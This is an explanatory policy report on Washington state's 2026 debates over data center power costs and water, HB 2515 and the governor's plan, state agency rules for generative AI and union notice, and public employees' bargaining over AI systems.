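The proposal could also have gone to the Legislature, but a data center bill, HB 2515, had died there weeks earlier. An endorsement from the task force might have helped a new bill, though probably not much, since the workgroup's endorsement had not saved HB 2515. The ideas came back without the task force later in 2026, when Governor Bob Ferguson proposed making developers bear the costs of the power they use (Robinson, 2026, *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost*).

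### What Maine's task force did

Maine's AI task force, by contrast, did make a recommendation that touched on data centers. Governor Janet Mills created the 21-member body by executive order in December 2024 and asked for its final report by October 31, 2025. Its members were state and local officials, legislators, educators, and business and nonprofit leaders, and ten technical advisers helped them.

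Mills asked Maine's task force to prepare the economy and workforce for AI, protect residents from harmful uses, and help public agencies use the technology. The assignment, as described in the Maine Governor's Office's *Task Force Releases Report on Artificial Intelligence in Maine*, doesn't mention electricity or data centers, so Maine's members had no clearer invitation to discuss them than Washington's did. Their 34 recommendations still included "a structured approach" for the state to use when responding to AI-related development projects, such as data centers.

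Maine's recommendation was much milder. According to the Maine Governor's Office, it called for a consistent way for the state to handle proposed data center projects. The office's description does not cover who should pay for power lines or what standards a site should meet. The recommendation is also listed among those on how government itself should work, which is close to the group's assignment. Washington's members voted on a more specific proposal, which would have imposed costs on an industry that already had a large presence in the state.

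## What data center rules have Washington's lawmakers and governor pursued?

Washington's most detailed attempt to regulate data centers, House Bill 2515, died in the Senate on March 2, 2026, more than seven weeks before the task force rejected its own data center proposal. Rep. Beth Doglio, an Olympia Democrat who chairs the House Environment and Energy Committee, had introduced the bill in January with 15 cosponsors, six weeks after the governor's workgroup delivered its preliminary report. Legislators ended one of the industry's tax breaks that session. In November, Governor Bob Ferguson proposed ending the last remaining one and reviving much of HB 2515.

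### Which data centers HB 2515 covered

The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2515* (2026), as Doglio introduced it, covered "emerging large energy use facilities". A site qualified if it had contracts for at least 20 megawatts of power and its main business fell under the standard industry code for data processing and web hosting. A site that drew 20 megawatts all year would use about as much electricity as 15,000 homes. Neighboring buildings with the same owner counted as one facility, so a company could not avoid the rules by dividing up a campus. Many of Seattle's small data centers would probably have been below the 20-megawatt threshold.

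The data center industry objected more to the bill's use of an industry code than to its threshold. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told Ford that the bill unfairly singled out data centers, since semiconductor plants and food processors can use just as much electricity. He had a point, because a utility can end up with an idle substation when any large customer leaves. Doglio's original version partly addressed this by directing regulators and utility boards to consider similar terms for similar large customers in the future. A House committee dropped that clause in February, which made the bill easier to criticize for singling out data centers.

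### The special tariff

HB 2515 centered on a tariff to prevent cost shift, which each utility with a large data center in its territory would have had to write by October 1, 2026. The UTC would then have had ten months to review the tariffs of investor-owned utilities, and elected boards or city councils would have done the same for public ones. Opponents of the task force's proposal later argued that the UTC and local utilities should decide electricity rates. HB 2515 would have left those decisions to them, within state standards.

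Doglio's original version would have required a data center to commit to at least ten years of service and pay for 85 percent of its projected demand whether or not it used the power. If it closed for good, it would have owed five years of minimum bills. A company without strong credit and plenty of cash would have had to put up a guarantee worth half of its total minimum charges over the contract.

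In the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 2515* (2026), the House Environment and Energy Committee kept the ten-year minimum but replaced the other numbers with general standards. Charges had to recover the cost of the equipment regardless of use, and exit fees had to cover any remaining costs. A utility could omit a required element if it explained in writing why that element would not help protect other customers.

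As written, the general standards could protect customers better than the original formula, even though they look like a retreat. Take the earlier hypothetical data center that needs $300 million of new equipment, paid off at $10 million a year for 30 years before interest. If it closes after five years, $250 million is still owed. Under the original formula, if the minimum bill covered only the equipment, the exit fee would be five payments of $8.5 million, or $42.5 million. The general standard would require the full $250 million. However, the outcome would depend on how firmly each utility and its regulator applied the standard, and a small utility district might find it hard to hold out against a company the size of Amazon.

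The tariff would also have applied to data centers already in operation. Those without a contract would have come under it by January 1, 2028. The original version set the same deadline for existing contracts, but the committee let them run until they expired or the parties renegotiated them. A utility could have forced a renegotiation if it was not recovering its full costs.

### Clean energy

New data centers, and existing ones that expanded substantially, would have had to get at least 80 percent of their electricity from renewable or other emissions-free sources starting in 2030. That electricity had to come from power plants with a start date of January 1, 2026 or later. Without that condition, a data center in Quincy could have met the target by buying hydropower from existing dams, leaving other customers to replace it with dirtier or more expensive power.

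The rule would have required a lot of construction. A data center that draws a steady 100 megawatts would have needed new plants averaging 80 megawatts. Wind farms typically average about a third of their maximum output over a year, so meeting the rule with wind alone would have taken turbines rated at roughly 240 megawatts. Because the bill counted electricity by the year, the data center could still have drawn power from gas plants on windless days.

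Doglio wanted data centers to use 100 percent clean power by 2035, but she backed a change to 2045, when state law already requires utilities to do the same. Diorio welcomed the matching dates. Legislators later passed a separate bill, SB 5982, which clarifies that large customers must meet the same clean energy deadlines as utilities, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Washington Legislature Punts Comprehensive Data Center Legislation to Next Year* (2026). The state therefore got the 2045 deadline without HB 2515, but not that bill's rule about new power plants.

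Utilities in Washington's carbon market receive some free permits to emit greenhouse gases, which softens the market's effect on customers' bills. HB 2515 would also have ended the free permits for power that goes to large data centers and passed the cost on to those data centers through tariffs.

### Power cuts in an emergency

Data centers would have had to use less grid power during an energy emergency if their utility asked. The industry fought this hard, making its usual argument that data centers cannot switch off and would have to run their generators. In Axios' *Washington state lawmakers take on data center costs* (2026), Diorio cited health records, banking and 911 location services.

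Those services would not have to stop, because a data center can leave the grid and keep running on its generators. The better objection is that the generators emit diesel exhaust. The bill addressed diesel only in a smaller requirement that data centers help lower peak demand by at least 2 percent of their maximum load, or pay for other customers to do it. That program could not increase the use of diesel generators, but the emergency rule had no such limit.

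Lawmakers dropped the emergency rule during the session. The Washington State Legislature's *Second Substitute House Bill 2515* (2026), which the House Appropriations Committee approved on February 9, includes the rule. The Senate committee's rewrite, the Washington State Legislature's *E2SHB 2515* (2026), omits it but still defines an energy emergency. The House probably removed the rule before sending the bill to the Senate, because the Senate committee's list of its own changes doesn't mention removing it. Davis Wright Tremaine still described emergency cuts as part of the bill in March, perhaps relying on an earlier version.

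### Disclosure

The disclosure rules were unusually detailed. Before or when it applied for a permit, a company would have had to publish three years of projected energy and water use, name the sources, and show that it had enough water. Every data center above the threshold would also have sent the Department of Ecology a public annual report on:

- daily and peak water use, and anything it discharged
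- cooling technology, including refrigerants and leaks
- annual and monthly energy use, with peaks and sources
- air pollutants and permits, which the House added in February

These reports would have supplied the statewide water figures that the governor's workgroup lacked. Companies did not want to reveal their cooling systems, which Diorio called "very much a competitive edge". Legislators could have addressed that concern by dropping the cooling technology disclosure and keeping the water totals, since a town that shares a well field with a data center mainly needs to know how much water the data center takes.

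Companies would also have had to disclose whether they were seeking power for the same project elsewhere. Several utilities can count the same planned data center in their forecasts, so the disclosure could have made the region's demand estimates more reliable with very little burden on anyone.

### The fee that was cut

The original bill would have charged data centers half a cent per kilowatt-hour, or about $876,000 a year for a site drawing a steady 20 megawatts. Ford reported that the state expected this to raise more than $30 million a year. Sixty percent of the spending would have gone to energy assistance, weatherization and electric equipment for low-income homes. The other 40 percent would have gone to higher education, including courses on quantum computing and AI training for educators.

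Rep. Mary Dye, the top Republican on the House energy committee, won an amendment in Appropriations that removed the fee. She argued that taxing data centers would make the state unattractive to an industry that had helped communities with few other opportunities. Rep. April Berg, a Democrat, had proposed an identical amendment and withdrew it in favor of Dye's. Berg still voted against the bill, saying she wanted to protect ratepayers but also knew what data centers had done for property taxes in Quincy.

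None of the fee money would have gone to utilities for lines or power, so losing the fee did not weaken the bill's protection against cost shift. However, the bill became less attractive to groups that wanted the industry to fund public programs.

### How the bill changed and died

| Provision | As introduced, January | House Appropriations, February 9 | Senate energy committee, February 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
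| Minimum charge | 85 percent of projected demand | Enough to recover equipment costs | Enough to recover equipment costs |
| Exit fee | Five years of minimum bills | Enough to cover remaining costs | Enough to cover remaining costs |
| Emergency power cuts | Yes | Yes, unless the utility justifies an exception | No |
| 100 percent clean electricity | 2035 | 2045 | 2045 |
| State fee | Half a cent per kilowatt-hour | None | None |
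| New tax exemption | None | None | One data center a year in one county |

The House passed the bill 51 to 41 on February 14, one vote more than the 50 required in the 98-member chamber. On February 24 the Senate's energy committee approved its version 7 to 2, according to LegiScan's record of the bill, *WA HB2515*.

Although the bill was meant to restrain data centers, the Senate version included a new sales tax exemption for them. It applied only in counties east of the Cascades that border another state and have at least 500,000 people, and only Spokane County fits that description. The state could have issued one exemption certificate a year until mid-2030, on conditions that included permanent jobs, union agreements for construction and green building certification. The committee's list of its changes doesn't mention the exemption or the removal of the emergency rule, so both probably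 came from the House.

The bill then went to the Senate Ways and Means Committee, which handles taxes and the budget. Microsoft opposed it at the committee on Friday, February 27. Lauren McDonald, who runs the company's government affairs in Washington, asked senators not to advance the bill without significant changes and called it "uniquely anti-competitive". The committee did not vote on the bill before the deadline the following Monday. Columbia Basin Herald (2026) reported that the bill never got a hearing before the deadline, but GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, quoted McDonald's testimony to the committee, so the bill almost certainly got a hearing but not a vote.

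Doglio and her allies blamed the companies. "Lobbying by the tech companies killed the bill," said Zach Baker of the NW Energy Coalition, a clean power group. Doglio said big technology companies readily make promises in press releases, but "their commitment evaporates" when states ask for accountability. Microsoft had launched a campaign in January to be a good neighbor near its data centers. After the bill died, a Microsoft spokesperson said the company supported the bill's intent.

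The timing fits Baker's explanation. The idea also had fairly senior support in the Senate. The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SB 6171* (2026) lists Majority Leader Jamie Pedersen among the 12 sponsors of a companion bill. But besides the opposition from Microsoft and Amazon, labor groups and towns that benefit from data centers spoke against HB 2515, which had barely passed the House. The committee never voted on it, so no senator had to explain a position.

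By then the industry had won several of its demands. The bill no longer included the fee, had probably dropped the emergency rule, and set the same clean energy deadline for data centers as for everyone else. Diorio still said the bill would hurt the state's ability to compete, and GeekWire's account doesn't identify the changes Microsoft wanted, so it is hard to know what version, if any, the companies would have accepted.

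Puget Sound Energy, the state's largest investor-owned utility, supported the bill's aims but told Ford that the bill did nothing about technology companies outbidding utilities for new clean power. Although a tariff can make a data center pay for its own utility's costs, it cannot stop the data center's owner from buying a solar farm that another utility needed, or compensate that utility's customers.

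On March 4, two days after HB 2515 died, the White House announced that major technology companies had pledged to cover the cost of the extra electricity AI data centers need. The pledge is voluntary and leaves open how to calculate that cost and what happens if a company pays too little. HB 2515 would have settled both questions in contracts that a utility could enforce.

### The tax break that ended and the one that survived

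Legislators had more success with taxes. In 2010 they exempted data centers in rural counties from sales tax on servers, replacement servers and the labor to install them. In 2022 they extended the exemption to King, Pierce and Snohomish counties around Seattle. The state's sales tax is 6.5 percent, so a company buying $100 million of servers saves $6.5 million in state tax.

Senate Bill 6231 ended the tax exemption for replacing or refurbishing equipment in existing data centers. Ferguson signed it around the start of April, according to *Washington state to end some data center tax incentives* (Plautz, 2026), and it took effect on July 1. New data centers kept their exemption for original equipment and installation.

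The replacement exemption was probably worth more to a long-lived data center, because operators typically replace servers every three to five years and might do so four or five times over 20 years. The Department of Revenue expected the change to raise $63.1 million by mid-2027 and $143.9 million over the following two years, GeekWire reported. Diorio called the change a "self-inflicted hit to the state's economy" and predicted lost jobs and tax revenue.

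The total the state has given up is less clear. Robinson cited a finding by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Committee, the Legislature's auditors, that data centers in King, Pierce and Snohomish counties saved $42.4 million over three years. That figure excludes the central Washington counties where most of the industry is. Front and Centered reported almost $200 million in data center tax breaks in 2025 alone.

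Ferguson's office estimates the revenue from the ended exemption at $60 million a year and from the remaining one at more than $25 million, together less than half of the group's total. *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* (Sundberg, 2026) reports that the governor's office did not answer a question about the gap. Part of the gap may come from exemptions that existing data centers would keep, or from local sales tax, but this is a guess.

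The state also has little evidence on whether the incentives worked. ProPublica found that state committees had audited the tax break only once, seven years before its article, and critics doubted that companies needed a tax break to come to a place with such cheap electricity. Grant County's experience partly supports that doubt, since it still has more applicants than it can supply with power. But its experience is less relevant to places such as Spokane, where power is not the same attraction.

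In late 2025, the governor's workgroup came within one vote of endorsing a statewide tax exemption for data centers. Baker voted no because it would widen the tax break, and told OPB that any incentives should come with stricter environmental requirements (*Should Washington's data centers generate their own clean energy*, 2025).

### The governor's plan of November 30

A year later, Ferguson reversed course, announcing at a Seattle rally that he would propose ending the exemption for new data centers in his 2027-29 budget. He also said he wanted the most comprehensive data center rules in the country. Doglio and Sen. Victoria Hunt, an Issaquah Democrat who had cosponsored the Senate companion to HB 2515, appeared with him and plan to carry the legislation.

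According to the Washington Governor's Office's *Governor Ferguson announces plan to end data center tax breaks* (2026), developers must pay for the power they use and data centers must not raise costs for existing customers. The second demand is stricter. In the earlier example, a utility buys extra power at 9 cents to supplement hydropower at 3 cents. A data center paying the average price of 5 cents would be paying for its power, but other customers' price would still rise from 3 cents to 5. To meet the second demand, the data center would have to pay the full 9 cents.

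Under the rest of the plan, as Robinson described it, data centers would have to meet strict water standards, contribute to the state's clean energy goals, and publicly disclose their water and energy use. The plan would also bar state and local agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements about data center projects. Companies use these agreements to keep their plans from competitors and land sellers, but the agreements can also keep residents from learning who wants to build and how much water or power the project needs. HB 2515's reports would have become public only when a company applied for a permit, by which time officials might have been negotiating for months.

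The table compares the plan with the two failed efforts. The task force's column reflects the reported drafts of its proposal.

| Subject | Task force proposal, rejected in April | HB 2515, last version | Governor's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power lines | Companies pay for upgrades | Data centers pay full cost | No added cost for existing customers |
| Extra electricity | Not specified | Data centers pay full cost | Developers pay for the power they use |
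| Water | Best practices from Ecology | Proof of supply and public reports | Strict standards and public reports |
| Tribal treaty rights | Best practices from Ecology | No specific rule | Not among the reported priorities |
| Clean energy | Not specified | 80 percent from new sources from 2030, 100 percent by 2045 | Contribution to state goals |
| Taxes | None | New exemption in one county | Ends the last exemption |
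| Nondisclosure agreements | None | None | Banned for public agencies |

The governor's plan overlaps heavily with the task force's proposal on who should pay, and goes well beyond it on taxes and secrecy. Its clearest omission is treaty rights. Rules on water and power would affect salmon, but a tribe could reasonably want more than an indirect benefit, especially since both the workgroup's recommendations and the task force's proposal included treaty rights.

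Ending the exemption could also hurt construction unions. Under current law, a company that wants the tax break has to build with a project labor agreement or a similar contract, pay prevailing wages and use apprentices. Those conditions would end with the exemption for new data centers unless legislators put them somewhere else. HB 2515 had its own labor requirement, but it covered only energy systems that a data center owner built to supply the site.

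Sundberg reported on December 4 that the bill wasn't final and that the policies under discussion resembled HB 2515. Doglio told Santos (2026), in *Washington state targets data centers*, that the bill would go further than HB 2515, especially on reporting and transparency. The announced priorities leave open whether the bill will bring back emergency power cuts, the fee, or the requirement for new clean power plants, the provisions that would show how much the governor is willing to ask of the industry.

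The Data Center Coalition's Khara Boender said that losing the tax break could make it harder for Washington to compete for investments that employ tens of thousands of skilled trades workers. The coalition had made much the same argument against HB 2515. Ferguson still told Santos, "It's getting done this year," and said companies were taking part in the talks. He pointed to public opinion around the country, where voters in dozens of communities had approved new limits on data centers in November.

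### The call for a moratorium

A coalition of more than 100 organizations wants the state to pause all new data center construction, according to *More regulation, end tax breaks* (Ford, 2026). The campaign wants the pause to last three years and apply statewide. In *Take Action* (McNealy, 2026), the environmental group Columbia Riverkeeper called on Ferguson and the Legislature to pass a moratorium. Front and Centered, which helped sponsor the rally where Ferguson spoke, plans to work with legislators on a moratorium bill for 2027.

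The groups mainly argue that the harms add up. In KIRO 7's *Washington groups seek three-year moratorium on new data centers* (2026), Jamie Hearn of Front and Centered said that air pollution and water scarcity "compound existing harms" in the same communities. Liz Emmens of Tri-Cities Data Center Watch, a local group in the state's southeast, complained of constant low-frequency noise, which neither HB 2515 nor the governor's announced priorities addressed. The petition *Washington State Needs a Data Center Moratorium!*, from Washington AI Resistance, also objects to AI itself, citing lost jobs and concentrated wealth.

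A pause makes the most sense for decisions that are hard to reverse. Baker told Government Technology that data centers would keep appearing while lawmakers debated and would be harder to regulate once built. That is true of their location, water supply and noise, but less true of electricity costs, because a utility can change its rates later and HB 2515 would have applied its tariff to existing data centers within two years.

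A three-year moratorium from 2027 until 2030 would cover the period in which regional planners expect much of the growth in demand. It could keep Washington utilities from building lines for projects that never open. But companies might build in Oregon or Idaho instead and compete for power on the same regional grid, and Washington would lose the construction work and property taxes. Ferguson, Doglio and Hunt did not endorse a pause. Their bill will go before the session that opens on January 11, 2027.

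## What would the proposal on state agencies' use of generative AI have changed?

The agency AI proposal would have changed very little for most of the state government. It combined statewide guidelines for generative AI with six months' notice to unions before consequential changes, and the agencies under the governor already had both. It could have mattered much more to universities, cities and counties, but only if legislators had written it into law. Task force members rejected it by one vote on April 24, 2026.

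### The rules state agencies already had

The proposal built on an executive order that Governor Jay Inslee issued on January 30, 2024. He said the state had a duty to be "thorough and thoughtful" in adopting such powerful tools, according to Golden (2024), in *Washington state to develop guidelines for agencies using generative artificial intelligence*. The order applies to executive and small cabinet agencies, which answer to the governor. *Washington EO 24-01 (Artificial Intelligence)* set a goal of helping the state adopt generative AI while balancing its benefits and risks.

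The order gave WaTech most of the detailed work. Working with other agencies, WaTech had to report on possible uses of generative AI, write guidelines for buying and deploying it, and set up risk assessments for high-risk systems. The order defines these as systems that create a high risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Its examples include uses in employment, health care and law enforcement.

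WaTech's *Initial procurement guidelines for public sector procurement, deployment, and monitoring* (2024) cover the whole life of a tool, from the decision to look for one to checks on its output years later. WaTech based them partly on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance from the US standards agency on finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. They also include the state's seven privacy principles, under which agencies should, for example, use as little personal information as they can and be open about what they do with it.

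Nearly all of this is advice, which WaTech describes as "best practices and recommendations". The main exception is in Inslee's order, which requires a company that sells an agency a high-risk generative AI system to certify that it has an AI governance program consistent with the NIST framework.

Agencies got firmer rules on December 11, 2025, when the state adopted WaTech's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025). They must now:

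- name a contact person for AI and list the applications that use it
- assess the risks of a high-risk system before they start using it
- check that AI-generated content is accurate
- give new employees basic AI training within 60 days, and repeat it at least once a year
- keep non-public information out of unlicensed AI tools unless a contract covers it

The policy was only four months old when the task force voted. A subcommittee that started writing in 2025 might reasonably have thought the state needed stronger guidelines, but by April 2026 that half of the proposal was much less necessary.

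### Where the six months came from

Inslee's order also called for a study of how generative AI would affect state workers. The Office of Financial Management (OFM), which handles the state's budget and personnel policy, led it with two other agencies and representatives of 11 labor organizations. The group held most of its meetings in November 2024, because many members had been busy negotiating contracts, and the report came out the next month.

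The Washington Office of Financial Management's *Impact of generative artificial intelligence on the Washington state workforce* (2024) records a disagreement over how much say workers should have. Labor representatives wanted a vote wherever the state makes decisions about generative AI, and a guarantee that workers who lost their jobs to it would get other positions with no loss of pay. The office's personnel division answered that management has the right to choose its own technology, and that deciding jointly with unions would probably cause "costly delays". It offered to disclose the tools it chose so that unions could ask to negotiate over the effects.

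OFM's offer became a rule on August 25, 2025, in some places almost word for word, with a requirement for six months' notice added. OFM director K.D. Chapman-See (2025), in *Directive on Implementation of New Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies for Represented Employees*, ordered agencies to tell unions about any generative AI they decide to use. Agencies must give their reasons, the planned start date and the effects they expect on employees.

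The six-month requirement is narrower than the duty to disclose. It applies only when a new generative AI technology "will result in a consequential change" in the wages, hours or working conditions of union-represented jobs. The directive does not define "consequential". An agency that is unsure asks its labor negotiator, who works for the employer, so management first decides whether unions get six months' notice.

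A union that receives notice can ask to negotiate over the effects, but the agency does not have to delay the launch during the talks. Agencies must still meet any other duty to bargain before making a change. For example, an agency that wanted to cut pay because of a new tool would probably have to negotiate the cut first, though it might be able to start using the tool in the meantime. The directive also prohibits agencies from relying on generative AI alone to hire, promote, discipline or evaluate employees. A person with relevant experience and authority must review the output.

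Like Inslee's order, the directive binds executive and small cabinet agencies. Chapman-See invited, but did not require, statewide elected officials, non-cabinet agencies, boards and commissions, and public colleges and universities to follow it. It does not apply to cities and counties. The directive has no end date and is still on the Washington Office of Financial Management's website, so it is almost certainly in force.

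### What the proposal would have added

Katy Ruckle, the state's chief privacy officer at WaTech, presented the proposal on April 10 as co-chair of the subcommittee on government. Ruckle said the six-month figure "came from an Office of Financial Management directive" that already applied to executive agencies, Citizen Portal reported. (Its AI-written summary turns Katy Ruckle into "Katie Rocco" and Sen. Marko Liias into "Senator Elias", but the task force's membership list makes it clear who they were.)

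| Subject | Present rules | Proposal, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | WaTech's guidelines and binding policy | Statewide guidelines |
| NIST framework | Basis of WaTech's guidelines; vendors of high-risk generative AI must certify a consistent program | Guidelines align with it |
| Privacy principles | Part of WaTech's guidelines | Guidelines align with them |
| Notice to unions | Six months before a consequential change | Six months before a consequential change |
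| Who must give notice | Executive and small cabinet agencies | Members discussed cities and counties; final scope not reported |
| Legal basis | Executive order, WaTech policy and OFM directive | A recommendation that legislators could have made law |

The proposal's NIST part was familiar to the agencies and even more familiar to the task force, whose members had adopted NIST's principles in August 2025.

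The biggest change would have been wider coverage. On April 10 the members discussed whether to apply the guidelines to cities and counties, and whether to make them mandatory for some public bodies and advisory for others. They left both questions to the subcommittee. Local governments can already borrow from WaTech's documents but do not have to. MRSC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policies and Resources for Local Governments* lists those documents.

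A law would also have made the notice period harder to remove. OFM can change or withdraw its directive without a vote, and a governor can do the same with an executive order, but legislators would have to pass another bill to repeal a statute. The reported discussion doesn't show that the subcommittee specifically asked for a statute, so the proposal might not have led to one.

### A tool that drafts benefit letters

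Suppose an agency under the governor wants to start using generative AI on August 1, 2027, to draft the letters that tell people whether they qualify for a benefit, how much they will get and how to appeal. Forty unionized caseworkers write these letters now. This would be a fairly ordinary use, since writing assistance was the most common use of generative AI in a survey of public employees by WaTech and UC Berkeley, according to WaTech's *State of Washington Generative Artificial Intelligence Report* (2024).

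The agency first has to identify what it wants to achieve and decide whether the tool is high-risk. The second decision can be difficult. Public benefits are not among the examples in WaTech's definition, but a letter that wrongly tells a family its food assistance has ended could do real harm, especially if it also gives the wrong deadline for an appeal. An agency could argue that the risk is low because a caseworker checks every letter, but that argument is weaker if each caseworker has to check 200 letters a day.

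WaTech's guidelines include a sample scoring method, in which 1 appears to be the most serious rating and 5 the least. The letter tool would probably count as having a high effect on people, because it deals with money and reaches many of them. It would score 3 if the vendor had disclosed the information behind the model and tested it for bias and errors, and 1 if the vendor had done neither. The method is optional and does not specify which scores require which kind of review.

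Under the proposal, an agency that decides a tool is high-risk must assess the risks before launch, get the vendor's certification and write an adoption plan. The plan must provide for checks on the tool's output at least once a year. It must also let people opt out, or explain why that would be too burdensome, and the agency must consider whether they should be able to get a human review.

Some duties apply at every risk level. The agency has to verify that the letters are accurate, train the caseworkers, and be open about how it processes personal information. Its contract must limit the vendor's use of confidential data, including to train other AI models. Under the privacy principles, the tool should get only the facts it needs for the letter rather than the whole case file.

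The agency also has to tell the union about the tool. If caseworkers can use the tool or ignore it, and nothing else about their jobs changes, the agency may not have to give them six months' notice. If the agency plans to raise the number of cases each worker handles, or to turn a writing job into a checking job, the change is probably consequential, and the agency would have to give notice by February 1, 2027. The union could ask to negotiate over training or workloads, but the agency could generally start using the tool on August 1 even if talks were still going on.

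Under the proposal, this agency would have followed almost the same steps on the same schedule. The proposal would have made a difference for other employers that send similar letters, such as a state university writing to students about financial aid or a county writing to tenants about rent assistance.

| Employer | Notice to unions now | Notice if legislators had adopted the proposal |
|---|---|---|
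| Agency under the governor | Six months for a consequential change | The same |
| State university | OFM invites it to give six months | Six months, if the law covered universities |
| County | OFM's directive does not apply | Six months, if the law covered local governments |

A union contract can separately require notice, so the county's employees would not necessarily have been without any protection.

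### The case for and against six months

Ruckle's main argument was consistency. The state had already tested the figure on its own agencies, at least in theory, and the proposal followed privacy and risk standards they already knew. But Chapman-See had issued the directive only eight months before the vote. An agency that gave notice on the first day could not have launched its tool until late February 2026, which left barely two months to learn from the results.

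Liias questioned whether one notice period could suit every tool and suggested "meaningful advance notice" instead. "There may be some tools where 6 months may not be enough time," the senator said. But the looser wording could also have allowed less than six months. An agency and a union could easily disagree about what is meaningful, and the agency would set the launch date. A minimum of six months, with more time for large changes and an exception for emergencies, would have met Liias's concern and kept a date that everyone could check.

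Members asked the subcommittee for more flexible language that would also read coherently alongside the bargaining proposal, according to Citizen Portal's *Task force debates extending bargaining rights when AI affects wages and evaluations* (2026). Two weeks later, Citizen Portal still described the agency AI proposal as requiring six months. If one member voted no because of the fixed period, a small edit might have allowed the proposal to pass.

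The industry group TechNet said that such a long notice period was unusual for new technology and could delay modernization that agencies needed. Any delay would depend on what else the agency had to do before using a tool. If buying the letter tool, reviewing its security and testing it took six months anyway, giving notice at the start would add no delay. If a tool were ready to use in two weeks, the notice rule would cause almost all of the wait.

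Agencies do not always choose when they get generative AI, which is a harder problem for a fixed notice period. WaTech warned in 2024 that vendors may add it to software an agency already uses without telling anyone. If an update to an agency's case management system added a button for drafting letters, the agency could not have given six months' notice. It could turn the feature off and wait, if the vendor allowed that. The directive covers "new" generative AI technology but does not specify whether a new feature or a better version of an old tool counts.

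Members also warned about shadow IT, in which employees use generative AI tools before their agency has approved them. A caseworker might paste a client's file into a free chatbot to finish a letter faster, and a long wait for an approved tool could make this more tempting. But existing policy prohibits it when the file contains non-public information and no contract covers the chatbot. The agency also cannot notify a union about a use it does not know about. Better training and a quick way to get safe tools approved would help more than a shorter notice period. The members also asked for clearer guidance for all agencies on tools that employees adopt themselves.

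### Cost and the payroll errors

On April 24, members raised concerns about cost and operational burden, but the reported debate includes no estimate of either. Writing to a union costs almost nothing, so the main burden would be the delay. In the letter example, if the tool saved each of the 40 caseworkers half an hour a day, a six-month wait would mean losing about 2,500 hours of savings. If the agency needed five of those months to prepare anyway, the notice rule would account for only about 400 of those hours.

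The burden could be heavier for a small city, which may have no labor negotiator or technology lawyer to ask what "consequential" means. That would be a good reason to exempt small local governments or give them simpler rules, but it is a weaker objection to a requirement that state agencies already had to follow.

Labor representatives and some members called the notice essential. Supporters of the labor protections pointed to payroll errors after recent launches of new personnel systems, and said workers would suffer real harm if they had no say in decisions that substantially changed their pay or hours. Citizen Portal does not identify the systems or mention any generative AI in them. If they had none, the agency AI proposal would not have applied to them, so the example is a better argument for notice of major new software in general than for this proposal. Notice alone would not have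 fixed the errors, though six months would have given payroll staff time to test the system and find some of them.

Citizen Portal does not name the nine members who voted no. Even if the business members, Koshiyama and the Republican legislators all voted no, two of the votes came from other members. Those may have come from state offices that already had to give notice and knew how much trouble it was, but that is a guess.

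### What the vote left in place

The task force could only give advice, so rejecting the proposal left all existing rules in place, including Inslee's order, WaTech's policy and OFM's directive. Agencies under the governor must still assess high-risk systems and give unions six months' notice of consequential changes. WaTech's policy is not due for review until December 2028.

Agencies may need these rules more often in the next few years. WaTech's *Washington's AI Strategy and Roadmap* is an 18-month plan, based partly on the AI policy, to move promising projects from experiments into everyday use. Each project that substantially changes a unionized job should lead to a notice under the directive, as long as OFM keeps the directive in place. Unions could try to get the same promise into their contracts, where OFM could not withdraw it on its own. They could not use those contracts to decide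 which tools the state adopts. The law bars most state agencies from bargaining over the use of technology, as the Washington State Legislature noted in its report on a bill to change that.

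## Should public employees be able to bargain over AI?

Most Washington state agencies cannot legally negotiate with a union over whether to use an AI system, even if both sides want to. The ban dates from 2002 and doesn't apply to cities and counties. House Bill 1622 would have lifted the ban for AI and required state and local employers to negotiate before adopting AI that affects workers' pay or evaluations. The bill died in February 2026, and in April the task force voted 12 to 3 against a similar proposal.

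### What the law requires now

Decision bargaining is negotiation over whether an employer does something. Effects bargaining, also called impact bargaining, is negotiation over how that decision affects workers. If a county wants to close an office, decision bargaining would cover whether it closes, and effects bargaining would cover severance pay and transfers.

A duty to bargain requires both sides to negotiate in good faith, but an employer can usually refuse what the union asks for. Police officers and firefighters have more leverage, because their unions can take a deadlock over contract terms to an outside arbitrator.

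State law sorts bargaining subjects into three groups, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1622* (2025). Employers must bargain over wages, hours and working conditions. They do not have to bargain over core decisions about running the organization, and the law forbids them to bargain over a few subjects. New software often falls between the first two groups, since choosing it is a business decision but using it can change a job. In a dispute, the state's Public Employment Relations Commission decides whether the business decision or the effect on working conditions predominates.

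For most state employees, the commission never reaches that stage. The Personnel System Reform Act, which covers civil service workers at state agencies and colleges, bars bargaining over the use of technology. A separate law, which covers cities, counties, state troopers and some college employees outside the civil service, has no such ban.

People disagree about how much that second law requires. The news site Washington State Standard (2025) reported that local employers must bargain over technology that affects wages, hours or working conditions. The Association of Washington Cities (AWC) says cities must bargain only over the impacts. Under the commission's test, each seems partly right. A city must always bargain over effects, but over the decision itself only if it is mainly about working conditions. A city manager buying a new kind of AI may not know in advance how the commission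 would rule.

### An AI system that scores employees

Suppose a state agency with 60 unionized call center workers wants an AI system that listens to their calls and scores each worker from 0 to 100. Supervisors would use the average score in annual evaluations.

Today, the agency can choose the system without negotiating, and the union cannot bargain over whether to use it. The union can demand to bargain over the effects, such as how much the score counts, whether workers can challenge it, and what happens to someone who scores badly. Even if a trial showed that the software misheard one call in ten, the agency could not legally promise in a union contract to stop using it, though managers could drop it on their own.

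The workers' other protections depend on whether the system uses generative AI, because OFM's directive on six months' notice and human review covers only that kind. The directive would apply to a system that used a language model to read transcripts and write assessments, but not to one that used an older kind of machine learning to predict a score from call length and tone of voice. Either system could give a worker a bad score, and HB 1622 would have covered both.

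Under that bill, the agency would have had to negotiate before adopting the system. The union could have asked it to reject the system, test it on volunteers first, or use the scores only for coaching. The agency could have refused all three requests, but the talks would have happened before it bought the software and trained its supervisors, when changing its plans would have been easier.

| Subject | State agency now | City now | Either one under HB 1622 |
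|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to use the scoring system | Bargaining forbidden | Depends on the commission's test | Must bargain first |
| Effects on workers, such as discipline for low scores | Must bargain | Must bargain | Must bargain |
| Vendor's later update to the system | Effects only | Effects, and possibly the decision | Exempt from the new duty |

### House Bill 1622

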